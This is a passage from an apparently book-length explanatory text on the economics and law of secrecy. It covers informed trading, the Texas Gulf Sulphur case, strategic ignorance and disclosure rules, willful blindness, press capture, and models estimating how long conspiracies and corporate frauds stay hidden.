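If informed traders try to hide, they should avoid conspicuously large orders. In *Stealth Trading and Volatility*, Barclay and Warner (1993) looked for this pattern in New York Stock Exchange trades in companies that became takeover targets in the early 1980s. They sorted the trades by size and added up the price changes on trades of each size.

Barclay and Warner found that most trades were small, but most of the price change came on medium-sized trades, of roughly 500 to 10,000 shares. If prices moved mainly because of public news, trades of each size should account for price change in proportion to their number. If big orders just pushed prices further, the change should be in proportion to the number of shares traded. Barclay and Warner concluded that informed traders concentrate on medium-sized trades, presumably because very large orders attract attention and a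 long series of tiny ones costs too much in commissions.

The evidence is indirect because Barclay and Warner couldn't see who placed the orders or what those traders knew. It also tests Kyle's general idea rather than his model, in which market makers see only the total of all orders and an insider gains nothing by splitting an order within a round. A fixed preference for medium-sized orders couldn't last, for the same reason that buyers with news couldn't go on dodging Girault's question. Once dealers notice the pattern, they charge more for medium-sized trades, and informed traders move some of their orders to other sizes. Computers have since made it cheap to split orders much more finely, so the sizes that mattered in the 1980s probably don't matter now.

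### An ore strike in Ontario

In November 1963 an American mining company, Texas Gulf Sulphur, drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario. Its geologists estimated by eye that the core contained 1.15 per cent copper and 8.64 per cent zinc over 599 feet, an extraordinarily rich result. The company wanted to buy more of the surrounding land before the owners found out. Its president told the exploration team to keep the result secret even from other officers and directors. The team hid the hole, deliberately drilled a barren one away from the deposit, and stopped drilling while the company bought land.

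Like the thief who tosses a coin, Texas Gulf acted as it would have if it had found nothing. An unlucky company would also have had a barren core and stopped drilling. Texas Gulf still had to make offers for the land, but explorers presumably made offers for a lot of land that turned out to be worthless. The delay lasted a few months.

The company finished buying land on 27 March 1964 and resumed drilling on 31 March. On 11 April New York newspapers reported a rich strike, which they seem to have inferred from the company's flying drill cores to the United States for analysis. The next day the company issued a statement playing down the reports, and on 16 April it announced that it had found at least 25 million tons of ore. The secret had lasted four and a half months while the company avoided visible signs of success, but it got out less than two weeks after drilling resumed.

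Meanwhile, some employees and people they had tipped off were using the same secret to buy the company's stock. Between November and the end of March, their holdings grew from 1,135 shares to 8,235, and they bought options on another 12,300. This put the company's plan at risk in the way Pahl describes, because a landowner who noticed the share price rising might have asked why.

The share price closed at about $17 on the day drilling began, $26 on 31 March, $36 on the day of the announcement and $58 a month later. About 45 per cent of the rise up to the announcement happened before drilling resumed. That is close to the half that Kyle's model predicts, but the figure falls to 21 per cent if the rise is measured to the middle of May. A sulphur producer's shares also rise for many reasons other than copper, so the match is weak evidence for the model.

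The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, sued the company and the insiders. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), a federal appeals court accepted that the company had a good business reason to delay announcing the strike, but held that insiders who knew of it should not have traded until the public knew. The defendants had argued that a single drill hole proved little, but the judges answered that the insiders' purchases showed how important they thought the hole was, since some had never before bought options or even the company's shares.

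## Choosing not to know

The Texas Gulf insiders got into trouble because they knew about the ore. A colleague who did not know the drilling results could have bought the same shares without breaking any rule. People can seek that advantage by deliberately avoiding information, which some economists call strategic or willful ignorance.

### When knowing does harm

Free information can't hurt someone who acts alone, because he can ignore it and do what he would have done anyway. But it can hurt someone when other people know he has it and change their behavior in response.

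Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, give the example of a government agency that wants to buy an internet connection. The agency needs one of two technical solutions, each equally likely, and publishes a report that lets bidders work out which one. Before bidding, a small firm can invest in either solution or in neither. Its large rival only decides whether to bid high or low. Each cell of the table lists the small firm's payoff first and the rival's second.

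| Small firm | Rival bids high | Rival bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in the right solution | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Invests in neither | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in the wrong solution | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If both firms read the report, the small firm invests in the right solution, which pays best whatever the rival does. The rival expects this and bids low, so the small firm earns 1. If the small firm publicly refuses to read the report, it can only guess which solution is right. It does better by investing in neither, which earns 2 rather than an average of 1.5 against a high bid, and 0 rather than an average loss of 0.5 against a low one. The rival expects this and bids high, so the small firm earns 2.

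This works only if the rival can see that the small firm hasn't read the report. If the rival merely assumed this and bid high, the small firm could read the report in secret, invest in the right solution and earn 3. The rival would anticipate this and bid low, and the small firm would again earn 1. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that the small firm could prove its ignorance by submitting its bid before the report comes out.

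*The Positive Value of Information* (Neyman 1991) proves that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium when his information improves and everyone else's stays the same, including what they know about him. The small firm's payoff would rise from 2 to 3 if it read the report in secret, so the harm comes entirely from the rival's knowing that it has read the report.

The agency loses when the small firm refuses to read, because it gets neither a low bid nor the right solution. Taneva and Wiseman conclude that anyone who gives out information to influence people has to make sure those people are willing to look at it. They also show that the option to refuse can leave everybody worse off, even when the person giving out the information only wants to help.

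### The bargainer who cannot receive a message

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the owner would sell for $16,000 if he had to. If the buyer first binds himself to pay no more than $16,000, the owner must take it or lose the sale. If the owner first binds himself to accept no less than $19,000, the buyer must pay that or lose the house.

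Now suppose they bargain by letter, and an offer binds the writer when he signs it. If both sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale. The owner knows that the buyer is traveling and can't receive mail. A binding demand for $19,000 won't reach the buyer in time to stop him from committing himself to $16,000. It can only lose the owner the sale, so the owner does better to wait for the buyer's letter. The buyer gets the better price because he can't receive a message and the owner knows it.

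Choosing not to know can also prevent threats. A racketeer who demands protection money from a shopkeeper doesn't want to burn down the shop, since arson could put him in prison. Committing himself to do it makes sense only if the shopkeeper will hear the threat and pay. Schelling notes that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he has no way to reach the victim's family. He suggested a law confining all the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, though he admitted it might be impractical.

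Someone who avoids messages doesn't need to hide his reason. A seller's silence about a bad lamp no longer helps him once buyers see through it, but Schelling points out that being unreachable can deter a threat even when the motive is obvious. Timing matters more than hiding the motive. A shopkeeper who is out of town when a racketeer's message arrives will lose his shop if the racketeer has already committed himself to the threat or doesn't realize that the shopkeeper is out of reach.

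Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, ran a laboratory experiment that confirmed Schelling's idea that ignorance can be a strength. One player, the proposer, chose between two offers, and the other, the responder, could accept or reject the chosen offer. The first offer always paid the proposer more, but chance determined whether it was better or worse for the responder, who knew which it was. The advantage of ignorance here probably comes more from avoiding blame than from commitment, since a responder may be more forgiving of a bad offer from someone who couldn't have known it was bad.

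### Tests that nobody runs

In the earlier examples, some lamp sellers had tested their stock and others hadn't, for no stated reason. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) let sellers choose whether to test. They found, paradoxically, that sellers test and reveal the results when the law lets them keep quiet, but may not test at all when the law makes them disclose what they find.

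Suppose lamps are worth anywhere from nothing to $1 and testing them is free. If disclosure is voluntary, a test can only help a seller, because he can show a good result and hide a bad one. Every seller therefore tests. Buyers know this, so a silent seller can't pass for one who hasn't tested, and unraveling leads all the sellers to reveal their results.

If the law requires sellers to disclose any test result, buyers can conclude that a silent seller hasn't tested his lamp, and they pay him the average value of 50 cents. If he tested it, he would give up a certain 50 cents for a price that could be anything from nothing to a dollar, and would average 50 cents. If he dislikes risk, or the test costs him even a penny, he won't test. Buyers then learn nothing about any lamp, despite the duty to disclose.

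Buyers aren't necessarily worse off for that. Suppose a test costs 10 cents and disclosure is voluntary. If nobody else tested, a seller could test his lamp, prove its value if it was worth more than 50 cents, and otherwise stay silent and sell it for 50 cents. He would get 62.5 cents on average, and the extra 12.5 cents would more than cover the test. As more sellers test, the price of an unproven lamp falls, which makes testing more attractive. In the end every seller tests, proves his lamp's value and keeps an average of 40 cents. Under mandatory disclosure, he would have skipped the test and kept 50. The right to stay silent has cost each seller 10 cents, and if buyers would use the lamps the same way regardless, nobody has gained.

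### Who may keep what they find out

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, separates information that only gives foreknowledge, like the lamp tests above, from information that can raise the value of what is sold. For example, a buyer who knows that a lamp is weak might put it in a hallway rather than a workshop. In the model, people have too strong an incentive to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary. Requiring sellers to disclose is desirable, but buyers may need to be free to keep silent to have a reason to look for useful information.

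Suppose a plot is worth $1,000 as pasture but has one chance in 20 of holding ore worth another $100,000. A survey costs $2,000, much less than the $5,000 the information is worth on average. If a buyer had to report what the survey found, the owner would charge the full value of any ore, and the buyer couldn't recover the cost of the survey. Nobody would pay for one, and any ore would stay in the ground.

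By this reasoning, Organ had a weaker case for silence than Texas Gulf. His early knowledge of the peace helped him without making the tobacco more useful to anyone, while Texas Gulf found ore that might otherwise have stayed hidden for years. But Marshall's rule protects both buyers.

American contract law treats buyers and sellers differently. *The Value of Silence* (Dari-Mattiacci, Onderstal and colleagues, 2025) quotes the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law. Under the *Restatement*, a seller should disclose a serious hidden defect, but a buyer ordinarily doesn't have to disclose facts that make the property more valuable. In its example, a buyer learns from government surveys that the land contains minerals and says nothing, and the contract stands. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman gave the usual justification in 1978, which is that sellers mostly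 learn about defects by chance, as when a homeowner finds termites, whereas buyers mostly pay for their information and would stop paying if they had to share it.

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues point out that Kronman's argument leaves out how sellers respond. An owner who knows that some buyers are hiding good news may raise the price for all of them, which drives away ordinary buyers and reduces informed buyers' profit. Buyers and sellers can also agree to depart from the legal rule. In the model, a buyer who has found that the land is poor says so to get a lower price, while a buyer who has found ore hides among those who never looked. The lamp sellers, by contrast, hid bad news among the untested. If departing from the rule is moderately costly, letting buyers keep quiet leads to more surveys and more sales than requiring them to speak. But they also find situations in which a duty to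 disclose benefits society more.

A duty to disclose can also discourage sellers from gathering information when it would be most useful. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that water underneath it is damaging the foundations. If she would have to show buyers a surveyor's report, she may prefer not to hire a surveyor, so that buyers can't tell her from owners with no such suspicion. Meanwhile, owners of sound houses may pay for surveys just to distinguish themselves from her. If surveys are useful mainly for getting water damage repaired, the owners who order them are then the ones less likely to need them.

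Even so, mandatory disclosure works better in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model. If disclosure were voluntary, the homeowner would hide a bad report, and the buyer wouldn't know to make the repairs. Voluntary disclosure can do better when the buyer takes silence as a reason to act. For example, a buyer who suspects termites because the seller said nothing can treat the whole house without knowing where they are.

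Bar-Gill and Porat add that a seller's right to stay silent becomes a duty to disclose if she must answer truthfully when a buyer asks whether she had a survey and got bad news. In their view, a legal right to silence therefore requires permission to lie in reply to that question. Marshall gave Organ no such permission, so Girault's question mattered a great deal.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) found a similar conflict for dangerous products between making firms disclose risks and encouraging firms to look for them. In their model, a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price, so some firms test even if they have to publish the results. More firms test if they can hide bad results, so more good results reach consumers. Whether that outweighs the loss from the hidden bad results depends on the case.

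Regulators could avoid this conflict by ordering the right tests, but they often know too little to do so. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test whether a flame would set a mattress on fire, but not whether the smoke was toxic. If a firm has to pay for all the harm its product causes, the disclosure rule makes no difference, for the same reason that Grossman's car buyer didn't need to know the quality of a car with a full warranty.

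### An excuse not to look

The sellers and bargainers described so far avoid information because of how others would respond to their having it. People also avoid information when nobody else will find out whether they looked, as Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang showed in an experiment published in 2007. One participant, the dictator, chose between options A and B, which determined how much money he and another participant received. The payoffs came in two versions.

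| | Conflicting interests: dictator / recipient | Aligned interests: dictator / recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In the baseline treatment, dictators knew that interests conflicted, and 14 of 19 gave up a dollar so that the recipient would get $5. In the hidden-information treatment, interests were equally likely to conflict or not. Dictators saw their own payoffs and could click a button to see the recipient's for free. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 per cent chose without clicking. (This is Zachary Grossman, not the economist who worked on unraveling.) Of the 16 dictators whose interests did conflict with the recipient's, only six chose the equal split.

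Dana, Weber and Kuang called this freedom to be selfish with a good excuse "moral wiggle room". In another treatment, they created it by keeping the recipient, rather than the dictator, uninformed. A computer sometimes made the choice if the dictator was slow, so a recipient who got $1 couldn't be sure that a person was responsible. That treatment is closer to strategic opacity, because the recipient's doubt could conceal a dictator's selfishness.

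Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined the results of experiments like this one, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could choose whether to see this information than when they received it automatically.

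Indifference to the recipient can't explain the fall in altruism, though it may be why some people don't click. A dictator who doesn't care what the recipient gets takes the $6 whether or not he knows the recipient's payoff. So some of the people who acted selfishly in ignorance must have been willing to give up money if they had known. They may have wanted an excuse to keep the money, or they may not have paid enough attention to look. These figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

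Vu and colleagues report further evidence consistent with excuse-seeking. Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which some people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money, which is hard to explain by inattention. In other experiments, people had to click a button to see the payoffs, and they readily did so when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse to be selfish. Inattentive people would have missed the button either way. Grossman and Hua still think that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may account for a sizable portion of the ignorance.

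The share of people who choose not to know also depends heavily on the setting. Across 14 of the articles in the meta-analysis, Grossman and Hua found that between 16 and 73 per cent of participants stayed ignorant, with a median of 44 per cent. Ignorance was much less common when participants had to choose explicitly whether to look, and least common when they saw the information unless they opted out. Time pressure made it more common. Some researchers found no effect, including in Norway and in experiments about donations. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly changed how many people looked.

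In one experiment by Grossman, Hua and others, about 70 per cent of dictators stayed ignorant when they could reveal the payoffs and choose an option on the same screen. About 30 per cent stayed ignorant when they first had to decide on a separate screen whether to look. The separate screen may have reminded inattentive people to look, or it may have removed the excuse by making ignorance feel like a decision. Experimenters can't tell which happened, because they can change the screen but can't observe the motive.

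Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, tested whether people avoid information because they think others do. Dictators first guessed how common ignorance had been in similar experiments. Some then heard about an experiment in which 10, 30 or 70 per cent of people had stayed ignorant. They were more likely to look at the information when they heard that most people had looked. Those who had expected widespread ignorance changed their behavior only when they heard the 10 per cent figure. Hua found no evidence that people exaggerated how common ignorance was to justify their own.

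The dictators in Hua's experiment knew that recipients would not learn whether they had looked, so if they wanted an excuse, it must have been mainly for themselves. They weren't trying to influence what anybody else did, so their choice was deliberate ignorance but not strategic concealment as defined here. Ignorance can also influence other people, though. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which ignorance could still protect people from blame. That gives someone who expects to face a judge or an angry customer a reason to avoid finding out.

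### Willful blindness

Courts have long dealt with defendants who arranged not to know. The doctrine of willful blindness treats some of them as if they had known. The leading modern American case is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011).

According to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*, the French company SEB held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Its competitor Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked an American patent attorney whether it had the right to sell its fryer, without telling the attorney that it had copied SEB's.

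SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known of the patent before it heard about SEB's lawsuit against Sunbeam. A lower court held Pentalpha liable anyway because it had deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court held that inducing infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, and that disregarding a known risk isn't enough. But it also held that willful blindness can take the place of knowledge.

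The Court's test for willful blindness requires that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Suppose a manufacturer copies a rival's product. He is negligent if he should have realized that there was a serious risk of infringing a patent but didn't. He is reckless if he knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead. He is willfully blind only if he believes a patent very probably exists and does something to avoid confirming it, such as telling his lawyer not to search for one.

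The Court concluded that Pentalpha met both conditions. Its chief executive knew that the fryers were for the American market and had chosen to copy a model sold abroad, which wouldn't carry American patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for hiding the copying from the attorney except to be able to deny knowledge later. That inference depended on Pentalpha doing something conspicuous. Bar-Gill and Porat's homeowner would probably not meet the test even if she strongly suspected water under her house, because she merely didn't hire a surveyor. She would come closer if she hired one and told him not to look in the cellar.

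*A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (Arner, 2011) describes willful blindness as a well-established doctrine, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Supreme Court had never before applied it to a civil patent case. The *Global-Tech* decision may also apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The vote was eight to one, and Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent indicated that the move was new (Rantanen, 2011).

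Kennedy objected that willful blindness isn't knowledge, and that judges shouldn't extend a statute to people whom Congress didn't include. He also complained that the Court seemed to be settling the matter for criminal law without hearing from criminal defense lawyers. He did not accept that a person who avoids the truth is always as blameworthy as one who knows it. He asked whether a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court is no worse than one who avoids finding out that the client is lying. The answer may depend on why the second lawyer avoided finding out, since asking too many questions can make it harder to defend a client.

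## Keeping other people quiet

Deliberate ignorance doesn't help once people know the secret. The Texas Gulf geologists had seen the ore, so the company's plan depended on their silence. Someone whose secret is known to others has to pay them, threaten them or make sure none of them knows enough to give it away. How hard that is depends largely on how many people know.

### Buying the press

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, worked out what it costs a politician to buy off competing news outlets. In their model, every outlet gets the same proof that the politician in power is bad, and each can publish it or be paid to suppress it. Voters learn the truth if even one outlet publishes, so the politician buys either all the outlets or none.

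Suppose an outlet earns 2 if it alone publishes the story, outlets that publish together split that 2 equally, and silence is worth 9 to the politician. She has to pay each outlet 2 to keep quiet, because an outlet that expects the others to stay silent can refuse the money, publish alone and earn 2. This is true even though five outlets that all published would earn only 0.4 each. Silencing four outlets costs 8, which is worth paying, but silencing five costs 10, which isn't.

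In general, she can buy the press if

n ≤ r ÷ (τa)

where *n* is the number of outlets, *r* is what staying in office is worth to her, *a* is what an exclusive earns, and τ is what it costs her to get a benefit worth 1 to an outlet. Cash might cost her little more than its face value, but a new law that helps the owner's car factory could cost her more than it is worth to the owner. If τ is 2, each outlet costs 4 and she can afford only two.

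When a politician has bought every news outlet, voters hear nothing whether she is good or bad, so the silence doesn't change their opinion of her. Girault likewise learned nothing when every buyer dodged his question.

New outlets don't always make the press freer, because some may open in the hope of being paid to stay quiet. Suppose that opening an outlet costs 0.5 and that the outlets have a one-in-two chance of getting proof against a politician. Two outlets could survive on honest news, each earning 0.5 on average. But an outlet that expects to sell its silence earns 1 on average, so four open and the politician pays them all to stay quiet. If the cost of opening fell to 0.15, six outlets could survive on honest news, more than she can afford to pay off, and the press would be free.

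Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media and highest for private media with many shareholders. In their sample of 88 countries, heads of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average where the state owned a large share of the newspapers, and 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher where the state owned more. They don't interpret these figures causally, and leaders who stay in office longer have more time to take over newspapers.

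One of their examples is Peru in the 1990s, where the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos kept written records and videotapes of his bribes. He paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. The model suggests this is because a majority is enough to win a vote in parliament, but one television channel that refuses a bribe can still broadcast the news to the whole country.

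### People on the inside

Unlike a newspaper, which gives up a profit by keeping quiet, someone who took part in the wrongdoing usually loses by talking, and so may keep quiet without being paid. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that conspirators who confess lose their share of the profits and may have to pay damages or go to prison.

Others want money to stay quiet. Dyck, Morse and Zingales mention in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) that Bernard Madoff, who ran a vast investment fraud, paid employees such as Frank DiPascali lavishly to keep them silent. The employees also stole money. The politician in Besley and Prat's model can make each outlet a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but an employee who knows about a fraud can come back and ask for more.

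When many people know a secret, threatening them costs less than bribing them, because the concealer has to pay everyone who is bribed into silence but has to carry out a threat only if someone talks. But the concealer has to be able to find out who talked, and anyone who is threatened can reveal the threat as well as the original secret.

The concealer can also divide up the work so that few people understand the whole. Fletcher Prouty, the American military's liaison with the CIA in the early 1960s, described how planners did this to limit the damage from any leak (cited in Hagen 2022, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*). But people can't take care to hide something they don't know is secret, so a pilot, for example, may talk about his cargo in a bar.

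### The odds of a leak

Someone may still reveal a secret by accident or because they have changed their mind. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how long a secret can last, given the number of people who know it.

Suppose each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, and one person's leak doesn't depend on another's. The chance that a given person doesn't leak is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak during the year is therefore

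φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as a hazard, the rate at which leaks arrive. If they arrive at a steady rate φ, the chance of having none in *t* years is e^(−φt). The chance that the secret has come out by then is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals. The NSA collected data on internet users through a program called PRISM, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. At Tuskegee in Alabama, the Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis without properly treating them or telling them what they had. The FBI's laboratory used unscientific methods to produce evidence for criminal trials.

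The date when a secret came out doesn't show how likely it was to have come out by then. Grimes assumed that the chance had reached at least one half. Setting L to one half gives

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ t)^(1/N)

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimate of p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

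He used the lowest figure, about one leak a year for every 245,000 people, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. He then applied it to the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. NASA's peak employment was 411,000, which makes φ about 0.814. The chance of exposure reaches 95 per cent when e^(−φt) falls to 0.05, and

t = ln 20 ÷ φ ≈ 3.00 ÷ 0.814 ≈ 3.68 years

The formula overestimates how long a group this large can keep a secret. The first equation gives 411,000 people a 19 per cent chance of getting through one year without a leak, but the second gives them 44 per cent. The two disagree because Grimes uses φ, a probability that can't exceed 1, as a rate, which can be higher. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) counts in weeks instead of years. Using weeks here nearly removes the discrepancy and cuts the 3.68 years to about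 1.8. The change makes almost no difference for groups of a few thousand.

The first version of the 2016 paper also contained a mathematical error. To allow for conspirators dying, Grimes let *N* shrink over time but kept the same formula for L. With 5,000 conspirators whose number halved every ten years, the chance that the secret had already come out rose to 12 per cent after 14 years and then fell. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced φt with the hazard summed over all the years so far, ∫φ(t)dt. In the same example, the chance then levels off at about 30 per cent. The 3.68-year figure didn't change, because its calculation keeps *N* constant.

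### What the limit of 1,000 people means

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". His own formula gives a less dramatic picture.

| People who know | Chance of exposure within 10 years | Within 25 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% | Years until it reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 1% | 1,695 | 7,327 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 10% | 170 | 734 |
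| 10,000 | 33% | 63% | 17 | 75 |
| 411,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.9 | 3.7 |

For 1,000 people over 25 years, φ is about 0.0041, so L = 1 − e^(−0.102), or about 10 per cent. Grimes calculates that the chance of exposure stays below 5 per cent for up to 1,257 people over ten years, 502 over 25 years and 125 over a century. These limits would suit a conspirator who wants to be nearly certain of success, but an outsider judging whether a secret could have lasted needs the chance that it survived, which is about 90 per cent for 1,000 people over 25 years.

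The result also depends heavily on *p*. With the FBI figure, which is 60 times higher, the same 1,000 people would be more than 99 per cent likely to be exposed within 25 years.

### Where the estimate comes from

Hagen objects that Grimes estimated *p* only from secrets that came out. Nobody can list the secrets that are still safe, so the share that has been exposed is unknown. Suppose 100 agencies each trust a secret to 1,000 people, and Grimes's *p* is exactly right. About four of the secrets would come out within ten years. A researcher who saw only those four, and assumed each had an even chance of coming out by the time it did, would estimate a *p* at least 17 times too high.

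Grimes admits that his sample may be biased in this way. His best reply is that he deliberately erred in the other direction by counting everyone on the payroll. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, its *p* would be about 100 times higher. He also points out that even small conspiracies, such as Watergate, have come out quickly. Nobody can tell which error is larger without knowing how many people knew and how many other secrets survived.

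Critics also object to the headcounts. The philosopher Dentith argues that Grimes's cases don't fit a model in which conspirators give themselves away. Snowden was by his own account an outsider who discovered the program, and the Tuskegee researchers published their work openly in medical journals. Dentith adds, in remarks that Hagen quotes, that people can work for a conspiracy without realizing it. Hagen thinks perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed a faked moon landing.

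With 300 people, Grimes's formula gives only a 3 per cent chance of exposure in 25 years. But that calculation counts only the people who know, while Grimes got *p* by counting everyone on the payroll. If 300 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, *p* would be higher, and a secret known to 300 people at NASA would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure after about 26 years. Ross makes the same mistake in calculating that a conspiracy of 100 people has only a 4 per cent chance of coming out in a century. With the higher *p*, the chance is 98 per cent. The critics are right that Grimes's 3.68 years is far too short if few people knew, but if they reject his headcounts, they must also recalculate *p*.

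Hagen also disputes Grimes's figure of 25 years for the Tuskegee study. The study ran from 1932 to 1972, but Grimes counted from 1947, when doctors were withholding penicillin that would have cured the men. Hagen replies that the count should cover the whole time people kept the secret, and that deceiving the men was wrong from the start. Counting all 40 years lowers *p* to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ and lengthens the 3.68 years to about 4.6, so the correction hardly affects Grimes's conclusion about the moon landings. Hagen argues that the case still shows that a theory can't be dismissed just because it requires several thousand people to keep a secret for four decades. That is true, but one case doesn't show how often secrets last that long.

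### When people talk and nobody listens

Hagen's examples show that a secret often survives a leak, although Grimes's model assumes that a single leak ends it. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed parts of the surveillance. Drake went to Congress first and then to a newspaper reporter, and the government prosecuted him. None of the three made the surveillance an acknowledged fact. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he brought proof.

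An unsupported leak is weak evidence, because an honest insider and a crank can say the same thing. Snowden, by contrast, had verifiable information. A concealer can therefore withstand some leaks if he keeps the documents safe and makes the people who talk look unreliable. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. Another group, including a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened.

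This objection doesn't necessarily mean Grimes's *p* is too high. He dated each scandal from the leak that finally exposed it, so his *p* already measures the chance of a successful leak. It does mean the chance depends on what proof exists and who has it, so a figure from one secret may not apply to another.

In 1999 the philosopher Brian Keeley made a version of the argument without numbers, saying that modern bureaucracies contain "too many people with too many different agendas to be easily controlled". Hagen replies that military and intelligence agencies seem to carry out covert operations all the time, and that leaks are fairly rare.

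Keeley has a better argument. When one inquiry after another finds nothing, people who still believe in the conspiracy have to explain why, and they often do so by adding the investigators and then the press to it. A theory that began with a few plotters ends up with thousands, who must all keep quiet. Ross answers that a few plotters could mislead the investigators instead of recruiting them. They could, but each new inquiry that looks in a different place makes this harder.

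Grimes gives a similar reply about alleged scientific frauds. Scientists check each other's data, so a few of them couldn't deceive a whole field for long, and most of the field would have to be in on the secret. Hagen doubts this because scientists may not look hard at a result they expected and wanted. The reply is strongest when many separate teams have produced the evidence. Ross thinks the argument doesn't rule out small conspiracies, but accepts it for climate change. About 150,000 climate scientists published on the subject between 1991 and 2015, so a fraud involving only half of them would still include 75,000 people.

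Counting the people who know a secret also leaves out what each would gain by talking. Hagen mentions Ted Goertzel's point that Soviet astronomers tracked the moon landing. They were few, but their government would have gained a great deal from exposing a fake. NASA could not have threatened them, and buying their silence would have cost at least what the story was worth to them, as with Besley and Prat's outlets.

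### Frauds that nobody caught

Secrets that never came out are hard to count, but less so for company fraud, because chance exposed one group of firms to much closer inspection than usual. In late 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American public companies. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems, as did journalists and investors betting that the companies' share prices would fall.

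Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their estimate needs two assumptions:

1. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies.
2. The extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients.

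If both are true, the share of frauds that normally come to light is

detection rate = share of other firms caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, if 6 in 100 former Andersen clients were caught but only 2 in 100 other firms were, then another 4 in 100 of the other firms were getting away with it, and the detection rate is one third.

Estimates of the share of frauds that come to light ranged from 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected to 0.52 for cases that led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines auditor-detected frauds with corrections to published accounts, because new auditors were most likely to find these. In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing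 by 0.33 gives an estimate that 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud every year, with an interval from 7 to 14 per cent.

The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, since some frauds must have escaped even the new auditors. That would make the true detection rate lower and fraud more common than estimated, so Dyck and colleagues call their 10 per cent figure a lower bound. But if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, that would push the estimate up. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of such a difference. Fraud was also exposed at similar rates in the two groups in 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded.

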